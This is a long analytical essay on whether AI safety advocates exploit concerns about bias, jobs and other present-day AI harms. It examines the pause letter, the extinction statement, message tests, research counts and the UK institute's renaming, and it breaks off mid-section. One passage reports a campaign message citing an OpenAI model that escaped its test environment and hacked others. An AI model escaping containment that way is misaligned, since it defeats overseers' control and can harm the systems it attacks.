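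Four of the cited experts objected within days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and asserted priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said of the citations, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that a citation didn't mean the experts endorsed the letter or that the Institute endorsed everything they thought.

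That is a reasonable rule for citations, and the letter broke it. The sentence in question is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and Bender and Gebru deny that language models have it. Their statement gave that phrase as an example of hype. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut and coauthor of the paper on near-term AI, had a similar objection. Her paper argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She would presumably accept that a more capable system could be dangerous too. But the letter attributed the danger to human-competitive intelligence, and her paper had argued that the danger doesn't depend on it.

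On a charitable reading, *Stochastic Parrots* supports the sentence given the Institute's view of the technology, because the paper argues that large language models harm society and the Institute believed that GPT-4 was already human-competitive at many tasks. The Institute and the paper describe the same products differently. But Bender and her co-authors plainly did not endorse the sentence, and endorsement was Tegmark's own standard.

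It is harder to show that the Institute gained any credibility by citing *Stochastic Parrots*. The letter cited eleven other works for the same claim, and few people decide whether to sign a letter by reading its notes. The citation certainly led to a public repudiation within about three days. Bender had already accused the Institute on Twitter of feeding the hype and pointed reporters and readers back to the paper, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Reuters reported in its headline that experts had disowned the campaign.

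Dori-Hacohen's criticism of Elon Musk was more damaging. She thought it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a warning about propaganda, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to start charging for access to research data, which she said had directly affected her lab's work on misinformation. Musk appeared to gain standing as a critic of a harm that his own company was accused of making worse and harder to study. This comes closer to co-option than anything in the letter's text. It counts against Musk more than against the Institute, though his foundation was a major donor to it. Tegmark said Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

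### How the Institute answered

The Institute published its answers to common questions on March 31, the same day as the DAIR statement. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it replied "Absolutely not" and listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labor, weapons and environmental damage. It said that it had supported measures against them, including the EU's AI Act and a US government framework for managing AI risk. Other evidence is needed to judge how much priority it gave those measures. The answer is also weak evidence that the Institute uses present-day harms strategically, because anyone asked that question would have to discuss them.

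The policy brief that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 12, 2023), is better evidence. It begins with existing harms, stating that AI systems can create misinformation that inflames political tensions, and that they already amplify discrimination and further marginalize disadvantaged communities. It cites a study that found large language models associate Muslims with violence. It then argues that the "current, frantic rate of development" will make these problems much worse, and moves on to unstable labor markets, cheap chemical and biological weapons, and finally systems that place negligible value on human existence.

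Here the Institute used biased software as a premise in its argument for slowing AI development. This is the appeal that critics describe, and it is more explicit than anything in the letter. But the Institute also used the brief to propose measures that would help the people it mentioned. It gave the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups, then called for mandatory outside audits of systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. It called for national agencies to keep records of incidents such as the arrest of an innocent person after a face-recognition error. It also recommended strict liability for general-purpose systems and those likely to be used in critical functions, so that developers would have to pay for harm without the victim having to prove negligence.

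Keeping a record of a wrongful arrest is a modest remedy for it. Still, the Institute didn't tell the story of the arrest and then ask only for limits on training large models, which is what the most serious version of the charge describes.

### Why people signed

The best evidence that concern about present-day harms helped the letter comes from its signatories. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for an MIT course and not peer-reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about, and almost none had much hope that a six-month pause would happen.

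Many signatories worried about more immediate problems, such as misinformation, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and scammers who clone voices to fake kidnappings. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter and that the task was to deal with "the clear and present danger". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he signed because the names already on it gave it a chance of public impact.

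So the Institute collected signatures from people who did not share its main fear, and it seems to have benefited, since Struckman and Kupiec credit expert signatures with the letter's rise to fame. James Koppel, a signatory who worries most about existential risk, said that the letter tried to get as many people as possible on board "with some common ground".

But it isn't clear that the questions about propaganda and jobs brought these people in. Struckman and Kupiec didn't show anyone a version of the letter without those questions, and people mostly said they signed because development was moving too fast and regulators and the public should pay attention. Somebody with those reasons might have signed a letter about loss of control alone. About three quarters of the people they emailed didn't reply, and signatories who were uneasy about the apocalyptic passages may have been more eager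 than others to explain themselves.

Even if the Institute borrowed credibility from signatories worried about present-day harms, some of them knowingly used the letter to gain an audience. Baeza-Yates, for example, thought the letter's demand was mistaken but signed it to publicize his own concerns.

### The extinction statement

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher and climate lead at Hugging Face, objected to the extinction statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, she called it "misleading" to put existential risk from AI on the same level as climate change and pandemics. She said those were concrete risks then affecting millions of people, while the destruction of humanity by AI was "very hypothetical". On this view, the comparison makes a danger nobody has seen more credible by associating it with a pandemic people had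 just lived through.

The objection works for pandemics, but the statement didn't mention climate change. Its other comparison was to nuclear war, which is also mostly a danger that people fear without having experienced it, yet governments treat it as a priority. The objection also doesn't describe co-option of AI's present-day harms, since the borrowed cause is public health. Some people who work on public health agreed to the comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories.

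The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war seems to have helped persuade at least one prominent signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had understood the statement to mean that AI was a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which to him meant one "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and his signature lent weight to a claim he rejected.

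The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement put off some members of the public. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, examines the reasons survey respondents gave for rejecting the statement. Some said that pandemics and nuclear war were much more dangerous than AI, or that the comparison was too extreme. Rethink Priorities pointed out that such people might still support action on AI, so the comparison may have lost the Center some support that a plainer sentence would have kept.

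Luccioni and Bender also accused the signatories of distraction. Luccioni thought companies like OpenAI were diverting public attention from data consent and the false information their systems produce. In a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bender compared the "AI bros" to people who shout about a monster so that nobody looks at their data theft, energy use and biased products. These accusations are about companies, whose chief executives signed. They fit the Center less well, because it is a nonprofit and doesn't sell a chatbot.

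Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He had said much the same in the press release, which called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling and named misinformation among the immediate risks. Its main point was that governments and the industry also had to confront a threat to human existence. Present-day harms are a concession here. The case for worrying about extinction would be as strong without them, whereas the Institute's policy brief used bias as part of its evidence. Mentioning these harms still helps the Center by protecting it from the complaint that it doesn't care about them.

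Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, asked on Twitter why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter. Hendrycks's answer that society has time for both problems doesn't quite address her question, because it can still leave the impression that the smaller problem matters less.

A week after that concession, the Center for AI Safety went further and endorsed three proposals in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*: legal liability for harm from AI, closer scrutiny of how companies develop general-purpose models, and human oversight of automated systems. The first two came from the AI Now Institute, whose researchers later accused safety organizations of co-opting engineers' vocabulary, and the third came from the EU's proposed AI Act. The Center said openly that scrutiny of training data could combat bias and also slow "the dangerous pace"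 of AI research, and that consensus would help get such proposals adopted.

The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that it hoped to gain from this appeal, telling its newsletter readers that it hoped "to build a broad coalition". People ordinarily build coalitions this way. But the Center handled the material carelessly. Its newsletter credited AI Now with the wording about human oversight that the Center's own policy document had attributed to the AI Act. The mistake made AI Now look like a closer ally than the policy document did, though there is no sign that it was intentional.

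### Advice on what to mention first

A campaigner who mentions jobs before extinction may simply think jobs matter. Intent is easier to see when campaigners discuss among themselves which subjects persuade people, or pay someone to find out.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is an open example. It treats catastrophic risk as important and supports continued work on it, but argues that extinction is the wrong frame for building public pressure. To get people to organize, vote and sign petitions, it says, "you have to meet them where they are." It makes an exception for politicians. A team of three at the campaign group ControlAI talked about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

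*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports this advice with a message test on 1,063 respondents. Of the themes tested, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper explains this partly by psychology, since people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. The paper was also published as *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, and it uses survey data from five countries to divide the public into segments.

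The most detailed advice comes from Engagious, a research firm that ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of tests, on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, in which participants turned a dial as they listened to show which words pleased or annoyed them. The firm concluded that one story in support of safety guardrails works with all four groups. The story starts with current problems (jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy), moves to emerging ones, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turns to future catastrophe.

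The four questions in the pause letter follow almost exactly that order. Somebody who follows the advice uses present-day harms to prepare an audience for another subject, which sociologists would call frame extension. But advice from a research firm doesn't show that a particular safety group took it, or that the group cares little about the harms it opens with.

Engagious' list of current problems leaves out biased software, wrongful arrests and underpaid data workers, probably because the firm wanted a message that would appeal to conservatives as well as liberals, and American conservatives often hear "bias" as a partisan word. Campaigners who follow such advice would appeal mostly to the worries of parents, workers and people who live near data centers. Those groups could also complain of co-option, but their complaint would differ from that of Gebru and Bender, who describe harms that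 seem unlikely to win campaigners many votes.

Leading with jobs also risks misleading people. Suppose a group's staff think AI may kill everyone, but its leaflet talks only about layoffs. A reader who joins and later learns what the staff believe may reasonably feel misled, even if every sentence in the leaflet was true. The arc that Engagious recommends avoids this problem if the speaker completes it, but not if a campaigner notices that the first part tests best and leaves out the rest.

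The Center for AI Safety took the more candid approach in 2023, when it introduced its extinction statement by saying that people found it difficult "to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks" and that a short statement would help them do so. A longer list of harms might have drawn more signatures, but nobody could have known which harm a signatory had in mind. Even the one-sentence statement left some doubt about what signatories meant, as Schneier's case shows.

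Experimental evidence also gives advocates less reason to hide their main concern. The forum post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. If that holds outside experiments, advocates can talk about extinction without reducing public concern about bias.

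### How often advocates do this, and whether it works

Safety advocates appeal to present-day harms often enough that the first condition isn't in serious doubt. The Institute did so in its letter, its answers to critics and its policy brief, and the Center did so in its press release, newsletter and policy document. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also did so in a June 2024 letter on the right to warn the public. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* quotes their list of risks, which runs from entrenched inequality through manipulation and misinformation to loss of control and possibly extinction. These are well-known documents, not a representative sample, so they don't show how common the practice is. Most of them spend a sentence or two on present-day harms.

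The second condition, that the appeal works, has much weaker support. Testing it would require presenting the same demand, such as a limit on training very large models, to two randomly chosen groups. One group would read an argument that mentioned biased software or lost jobs, and the other an argument that did not. If the first group supported the demand more, or trusted the speaker more, the appeal would have the effect that critics allege. The test with 1,063 respondents compared themes with one another. Its results suggest that people respond more strongly to jobs than to extinction, but they don't show that mentioning jobs makes people readier to act on extinction. People might just support a law on jobs. Focus groups are also a poor basis for estimating how a whole population would respond.

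Signature counts can't isolate the effect of mentioning propaganda or jobs either. The Institute's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, but the two differ in their demands, publicity and year of publication.

The successes that safety advocates claim with officials suggest, by contrast, that they can get a hearing from politicians without borrowing anything from the ethics community. According to the Center's newsletter, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only months before the statement. Afterward, the administration's research plan called for work on existential risk, and the British prime minister shared the statement online. The Center has an interest in crediting the statement, and the plan may have owed nothing to it.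 But the one-sentence statement mentioned no present-day harms, and ControlAI also won its parliamentary supporters by talking about extinction. If these accounts are right, appeals to present-day harms would matter mainly for mobilizing the public, where the message tests suggest they would help.

There is also one claimed case of borrowing in the opposite direction. The Institute said that UNESCO used the pause letter, within days of its publication, to press governments for faster progress on UNESCO's own AI ethics principles.

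## How much priority safety advocates give to present-day harms

Whether safety advocates co-opt present-day harms depends on what they do about the harms they mention. An advocate who cites biased software in a speech and then works for years to get it fixed has not co-opted the issue. Outsiders can look at where the movement's money goes, what its researchers study, what its campaigners ask lawmakers for, which careers it recommends, and how advocates behave once a harm becomes politically risky to campaign against. Each shows something about priorities, but a critic who relies on only one can easily go wrong.

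### Whether beliefs settle the question

Some critics think the safety community's beliefs commit it to neglecting people alive today. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argues that on the longtermist view, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be that trillions of future people would never be born. Torres argues that, on this view, preventing that loss could justify neglecting or even harming people now alive.

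Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper places longtermism in a larger family of ideas. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper with the question of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, became a dominant goal in the field. Gebru and Torres attribute this to a set of overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism is a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning. The other two are effective altruism and longtermism.

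Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym captures assumptions common in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will determine much of the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan also finds little evidence that anyone acts on the alarming thought experiments Torres quotes, which resemble ones academic philosophers often discuss. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that this carries a danger.

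Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years. Longtermism might even make climate change a higher priority, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand.

Brennan seems right that nobody can deduce a group's spending from its philosophy. Gebru and Torres mainly try to explain why people are trying to build AGI. Their account suggests a possible motive for neglecting present-day harms, but it doesn't measure how much they are neglected.

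### Money

Brennan says large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) generally take a "portfolio" approach, supporting both charities that mainly help people alive now and charities that mainly help future people. This is the one claim Brennan makes that could be checked against accounts. Brennan compares the funders to fruit pickers, who do better by taking the easily reached apples from many trees than by stripping the tree with the most apples.

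That is a good answer to the accusation that longtermists don't care about people alive today, but a weaker one to the charge of co-option. A funder can give generously to buy malaria nets and still give almost nothing to help people harmed by AI systems, such as a man whom police arrested after a face-recognition error. The comparison with fruit picking suggests why. A funder looking for the most good per dollar will compare research on biased hiring software with both malaria nets and work to prevent extinction, and may rank it below both.

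Brennan gives no amounts, and a list of grants would be hard to sort by the harms they address. If a foundation pays a law professor to study the liability of AI developers, for example, the research could help someone sue over a discriminatory credit score and could also deter a company from releasing a dangerous model. Classifying a few such grants one way or the other can make the share for present-day harms look large or small. The most useful comparison would be between the share of a funder's AI grants that goes to harms from systems already in use and how prominently the funder and its grantees discuss those harms in public.

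Funding can also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with a field's priorities. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022. Its grants strengthened those communities and their influence on how outsiders think about AI. Then his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. That year's grants therefore partly reflected one donor's wealth, not just the field's priorities.

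### What safety researchers publish

Published research is easier to count, and Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have counted it twice, with results that seem at first to disagree.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety research is about existential risk. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. They screened nearly 2,800 candidates, kept 383, and sorted those by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data that makes a system perform badly. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, included the papers that discussed existential risk directly.

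The review is good evidence that "AI safety" can cover much more than extinction, but poor evidence about safety advocates, because the search term "robust" picks up engineers who may never have thought of themselves as part of a safety community. The search ended on November 1, 2023, and left out most preprints and everything on the AI Alignment Forum and the related site LessWrong, where the community does much of its thinking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem instead of relying on academia. A search of academic databases would tend to miss those researchers.

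Critics in AI ethics also want a different kind of breadth from the one Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found. For example, a classifier that handles mislabeled photographs well may still fail for darker-skinned women.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), deals with much of this. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from a list of 35 safety labs and from individual researchers. The labs include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety, but also Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For comparison, they took all 1,770 papers presented since 2018 at two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. They used software to compare the vocabulary of the two collections. One of them then read each title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories.

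The results on bias support the critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe methods for understanding and reducing AI-driven bias as "lacking" in safety research. Safety researchers almost never involve the people a system affects in their studies, as ethics researchers often do. Ethics researchers also examine AI's current effects on labor and the environment in much more detail than safety researchers, who are more interested in what the world might look like after AGI. Ethics researchers do almost all the work on some subjects, such as software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and the lack of any way to contest an automated decision.

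Safety researchers have published more than ethics researchers on misuse, including malicious deepfakes, and on attacks against AI systems. Both fields work on privacy techniques such as machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The charge that safety advocates give present-day harms low priority therefore fits some harms better than others. Advocates who warn about deepfakes can cite work by safety researchers, but there is much less of it on biased hiring software.

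Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method of collecting papers may exaggerate the gap. They excluded papers that did not focus on AI safety and papers about a single application, and either rule might have removed a safety lab's study of biased hiring software. They didn't screen the ethics conferences in the same way, so a safety researcher's paper on bias at FAccT would count as ethics research. These effects probably don't explain most of the difference, because the two fields use such different vocabularies, but "lacking" doesn't mean that there is no such work.

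The gap may also be shrinking. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh represented the meaning of each title and abstract as a list of numbers, and measured how similar the two collections were each year. The collections grew more alike, mainly because safety papers moved toward the typical ethics paper. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may recently have made all scientific prose more uniform. Both communities also began writing about the same chatbots after 2022, which would bring their vocabularies closer even if their priorities had not changed.

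Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe the practice critics complain of, which they call "superficial co-optation". When the two fields merely coexist, sharing conferences but avoiding each other's hard questions, people can invoke the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. The paper gives no example, and the term could apply to either community.

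Counting the topics safety advocates work on misses the ways their work reduces present-day harms as a side effect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe research on training models with people's ratings of their answers, and on filters that screen what a model receives and produces. These techniques can reduce hate speech from today's chatbots, and safety researchers are looking for successors that would work on systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Someone who builds such a filter to prepare for superintelligence has not given hate speech much priority, but the filter protects people from it regardless of the motive.

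Some safety research is also open about what it leaves out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical agenda, states that it neglects "many non-existential safety and social issues". It mentions present-day problems mostly as analogues of existential ones, on which the two fields could collaborate. The agenda clearly gives present-day harms low priority, but because it says so, readers have little reason to feel that it exploits their concern.

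### How the field describes itself and whom it recruits

If a field is defined in terms of catastrophe, its researchers are likely to treat other harms as someone else's job. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that safety researchers often use such a narrow definition, and their evidence is quotations.

The AI Alignment Forum's main stated reason for existing is that misaligned powerful AIs may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins an introduction to the field with the worry that humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The researcher Samuel Bowman uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, though he admits that "AI safety" can mean other things.

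Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not draw a systematic sample, and they also quote broad definitions, including one from the US AI Safety Institute. Organizations founded to prevent catastrophe will naturally describe themselves in those terms. Decisions would also show how people apply a definition more clearly than quotations from prominent people do. Examples include which papers a safety workshop rejects and whether a fellowship turns away bias researchers.

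Ahmed and colleagues come closer to studying what safety advocates do. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four activities: online forums and career advising, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that these activities reinforce one another, and that members now carry the community's ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organizations. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, and ends up building language models at a technology company to reduce their risks.

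Ahmed and colleagues interpret how the AI safety community works, but they do not measure what it neglects. They deliberately leave out the AI ethics community, so their study cannot show whether the safety community's habits are unusual. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and their own views on which questions matter. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' view that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer scientists can publish. The issue was openly critical of the industry, so readers can expect the analysis to share that perspective.

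Career advice is a useful measure of priority because advisers have to rank problems in public. According to Brennan, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good, describes nuclear security as one of the best known ways to improve the long-term future but "less pressing than our highest priority areas". If preventing nuclear war is not among its highest priorities, work on biased hiring software probably isn't either.

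But advisers of this kind ask where one more person would achieve the most, which is a different question from how bad a problem is. They may rank a field low because many capable people already work in it, or because they see no promising way to make progress. A ranking also doesn't show how many readers follow the advice. It does let people see the advisers' priorities before signing up, which a campaign leaflet may not.

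### Companies, funders, researchers and campaigners

Most of the evidence so far concerns researchers, but critics often draw conclusions about "AI safety" as a whole. For the charge to hold, the same actor has to meet all of its conditions. A foundation that never mentions bias and a campaigner who mentions it constantly but controls no budget can't be counted together as one co-opter unless the foundation pays for the campaign.

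The best recent evidence on AI companies comes from a study of their language. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzed how 75 public documents about safety from three major chatbot developers assign authority and blame. It found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments while leaving it unclear who would be accountable. The companies described risk as large and urgent, to be handled by constant monitoring and gradual release, and proposed to govern it through their own committees and selective calls for regulation. The paper mentions OpenAI's plan for teaching teenagers about AI, which treats users' knowledge as an important part of safety. The plan concerns a present-day harm, but it relies partly on the people at risk to protect themselves.

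De and colleagues start from a feminist account of safety that covers inclusion, fairness and accountability, so company documents were unlikely to satisfy them. Their method also doesn't measure what a company spends on preventing discrimination or protecting children, and a company might do more than its documents suggest.

Campaign groups spend much of their effort trying to change policy, so their requests are good evidence of their priorities. But a request takes little effort to write. A lobbyist who has ten minutes with a senator may raise only one of seven requests, and readers of the policy brief can't tell which. Requests that a group repeats are stronger evidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory audits, incident records and strict liability, all of which could help people harmed by current systems. Its 2025 petition asked for a ban on superintelligence.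 A single petition doesn't establish the Institute's whole agenda, but the change shows which demand it thought worth a petition of its own.

PauseAI's priorities are easier to identify because the campaign is named after its main demand, a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. A pause would not correct a biased system that a bank already uses, though it might stop a company from replacing that system with something worse.

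| Kind of actor | Evidence about priority | What it suggests | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | De and colleagues found unclear accountability in 75 safety documents; Silva found that most company safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination | Low priority in safety policy, though other teams may handle the harms | Spending and staff for fairness, content moderation and data workers' conditions |
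| Funders (Coefficient Giving) | Brennan describes a portfolio that includes help for people alive now, without amounts | Concern for present people, but not necessarily for people whom AI harms | The share of AI grants that goes to harms from systems in use |
| Research groups | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, to July 2025 | Low priority for bias and labor, higher for misuse and privacy | A count by author that includes what safety researchers publish at ethics conferences |
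| Campaign groups: Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, PauseAI | The Institute's 2023 policy brief and 2025 petition; the Center's 2023 endorsement of three proposals from the ethics side and the EU; PauseAI's central demand | Second place, with some real requests from the Institute and the Center | Lobbying records that show which requests each group kept making after 2023 |

Independent advocates have a fair complaint when critics use evidence about AI companies against them. Google lost its best-known ethics researcher in a dispute over a paper, Microsoft dismissed an ethics team, and most companies leave discrimination out of their safety frameworks. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute did none of this. They sell no chatbots and want to stop companies from building more powerful ones. The term TESCREAL adds to the confusion because it puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen under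 one label, although Yudkowsky is trying to prevent what Andreessen wants to speed up. Evidence that AI companies talk about safety and neglect data workers counts against the companies, but not against their opponents unless the opponents have done the same.

The reply works less well when advocates have ties to companies. The community that Ahmed and colleagues describe has members throughout the technology industry, and De and colleagues argue that corporate framing shapes safety research. The organizations on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list range from small nonprofits to Meta. Someone who warns about extinction while working at OpenAI can't disown the company's treatment of data workers as easily as a PauseAI volunteer can, though much depends on whether she had any say in it.

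The fact that a nonprofit took no part in companies' exploitation of data workers is also no evidence that it has done anything about it. It may have mentioned those workers in its leaflets for years without doing anything to help them.

### When Britain's safety institute dropped bias

Bell's account of interest convergence suggests that people's priorities are clearest when acting on them means giving something up. By early 2025, concern about bias had become a political liability in Washington, where the Trump administration associated AI safety with wokeness. The British government then changed the remit of an institute that many safety advocates valued.

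The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the gravest dangers. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was addressing those through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce discrimination.

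How much the institute gave up is disputed. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities its team had "always focussed on". Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said security had been its focus from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that the remit until then had also covered AI's wider effects on society.

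The government's defense is awkward, and it bears on the charge of co-option. If the institute did serious work on bias before 2025, it has dropped something valuable. If it never did much, Sunak invoked bias when he founded an institute that gave it little priority, which is close to what critics accuse safety advocates of doing. But Sunak made that appeal as head of government, and he may have meant that the institute would address other harms later.

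After the change, the institute still covered both present-day and future harms. Kyle's letter announced a new team on criminal misuse and gave fraud and child sexual abuse, both of which have victims now, as examples of what the institute would tackle. It also kept in scope the possibility that AI models might become dangerous without people directing them. The harms that fell out of scope were those Kyle did not consider matters of security. A biased benefits system that wrongly accuses thousands of people was out of scope because there is no criminal behind it.

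The objections in the press came from people who work mainly on present-day harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had dropped bias from the scope of its AI institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the move another "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned of the danger of using commercial AI in defense, because the renamed institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

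Birtwistle and Kyle both cited the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, for opposite purposes. Kyle used it to support the institute's attention to models that escape human direction. Birtwistle used it as evidence that AI systems already cause discriminatory outcomes, in the longer version of the objection that appeared in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Bengio, who helped the Future of Life Institute with its pause letter, is one of the safety community's most prominent figures. His report treated discrimination as an established harm a few weeks before the British government stopped asking its institute to focus on that harm.

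*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an American AI safety lobbying group separate from the Center for AI Safety, attributes the institute's new name to two trends. Governments increasingly see technology as a form of national power, and some people had stretched "AI safety" to include ideas such as emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". It says the institute would now concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator. The paper may explain the decision without welcoming it, but an ally of the ethics community would not call part of that community's subject partisan. The description also fits an earlier worry in a White House advisory committee that fights over "woke AI" would spread to work on biological weapons.

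Hogarth is the clearest example of a safety advocate who publicly backed the change, but he chaired the institute and could hardly have withheld his support without resigning. People in the field who began saying "AI security" themselves protected their own subject by giving up the word "safety", which left work on bias slightly less protected.

None of this quite tests the charge. The Center for AI Policy did not build its case on biased credit scores, but the Future of Life Institute did in its 2023 policy brief, and the Center for AI Safety endorsed proposals partly because they could combat bias. A protest from either of these two when the British institute narrowed its remit would be good evidence that their concern about bias was sincere. The Independent quoted neither, but a newspaper looking for reactions to the loss of work on bias would probably call the Ada Lovelace Institute first.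 Silence would also be hard to interpret, since organizations of every kind save their protests for their own issue. Few ethics groups would have complained if Kyle had cut work on loss of control instead, but those that had never cited loss of control in their own favor would have had no obligation to, unlike safety groups that had cited bias.

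## Whether low priority is compatible with sincere concern

A safety group that kept quiet when the British institute dropped bias may still care about bias. Most people care about more problems than they work on. A cancer researcher who has never done anything about malaria isn't indifferent to it, and if she mentions malaria in a lecture, nobody accuses her of exploiting it. Safety advocates' main defense is that they are in the same position. It has four premises:

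1. A person can care about a harm without ranking it first.
2. Money and time are limited, so people who want to prevent harm have to rank harms.
3. Given what safety advocates believe about AI, they can reasonably rank extinction above present-day harms.
4. Someone who ranks one harm above another can mention both without bad faith.

Few critics would deny that people have to set priorities, or that they can care about a harm they rank second. Hinton, for example, said that digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias, but in the fuller version that Häggström quotes, he added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The serious disagreements are about whether the ranking is reasonable and what it entitles an advocate to do with the lower-ranked harm.

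### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, enough for one of two projects. All the numbers in this example are invented.

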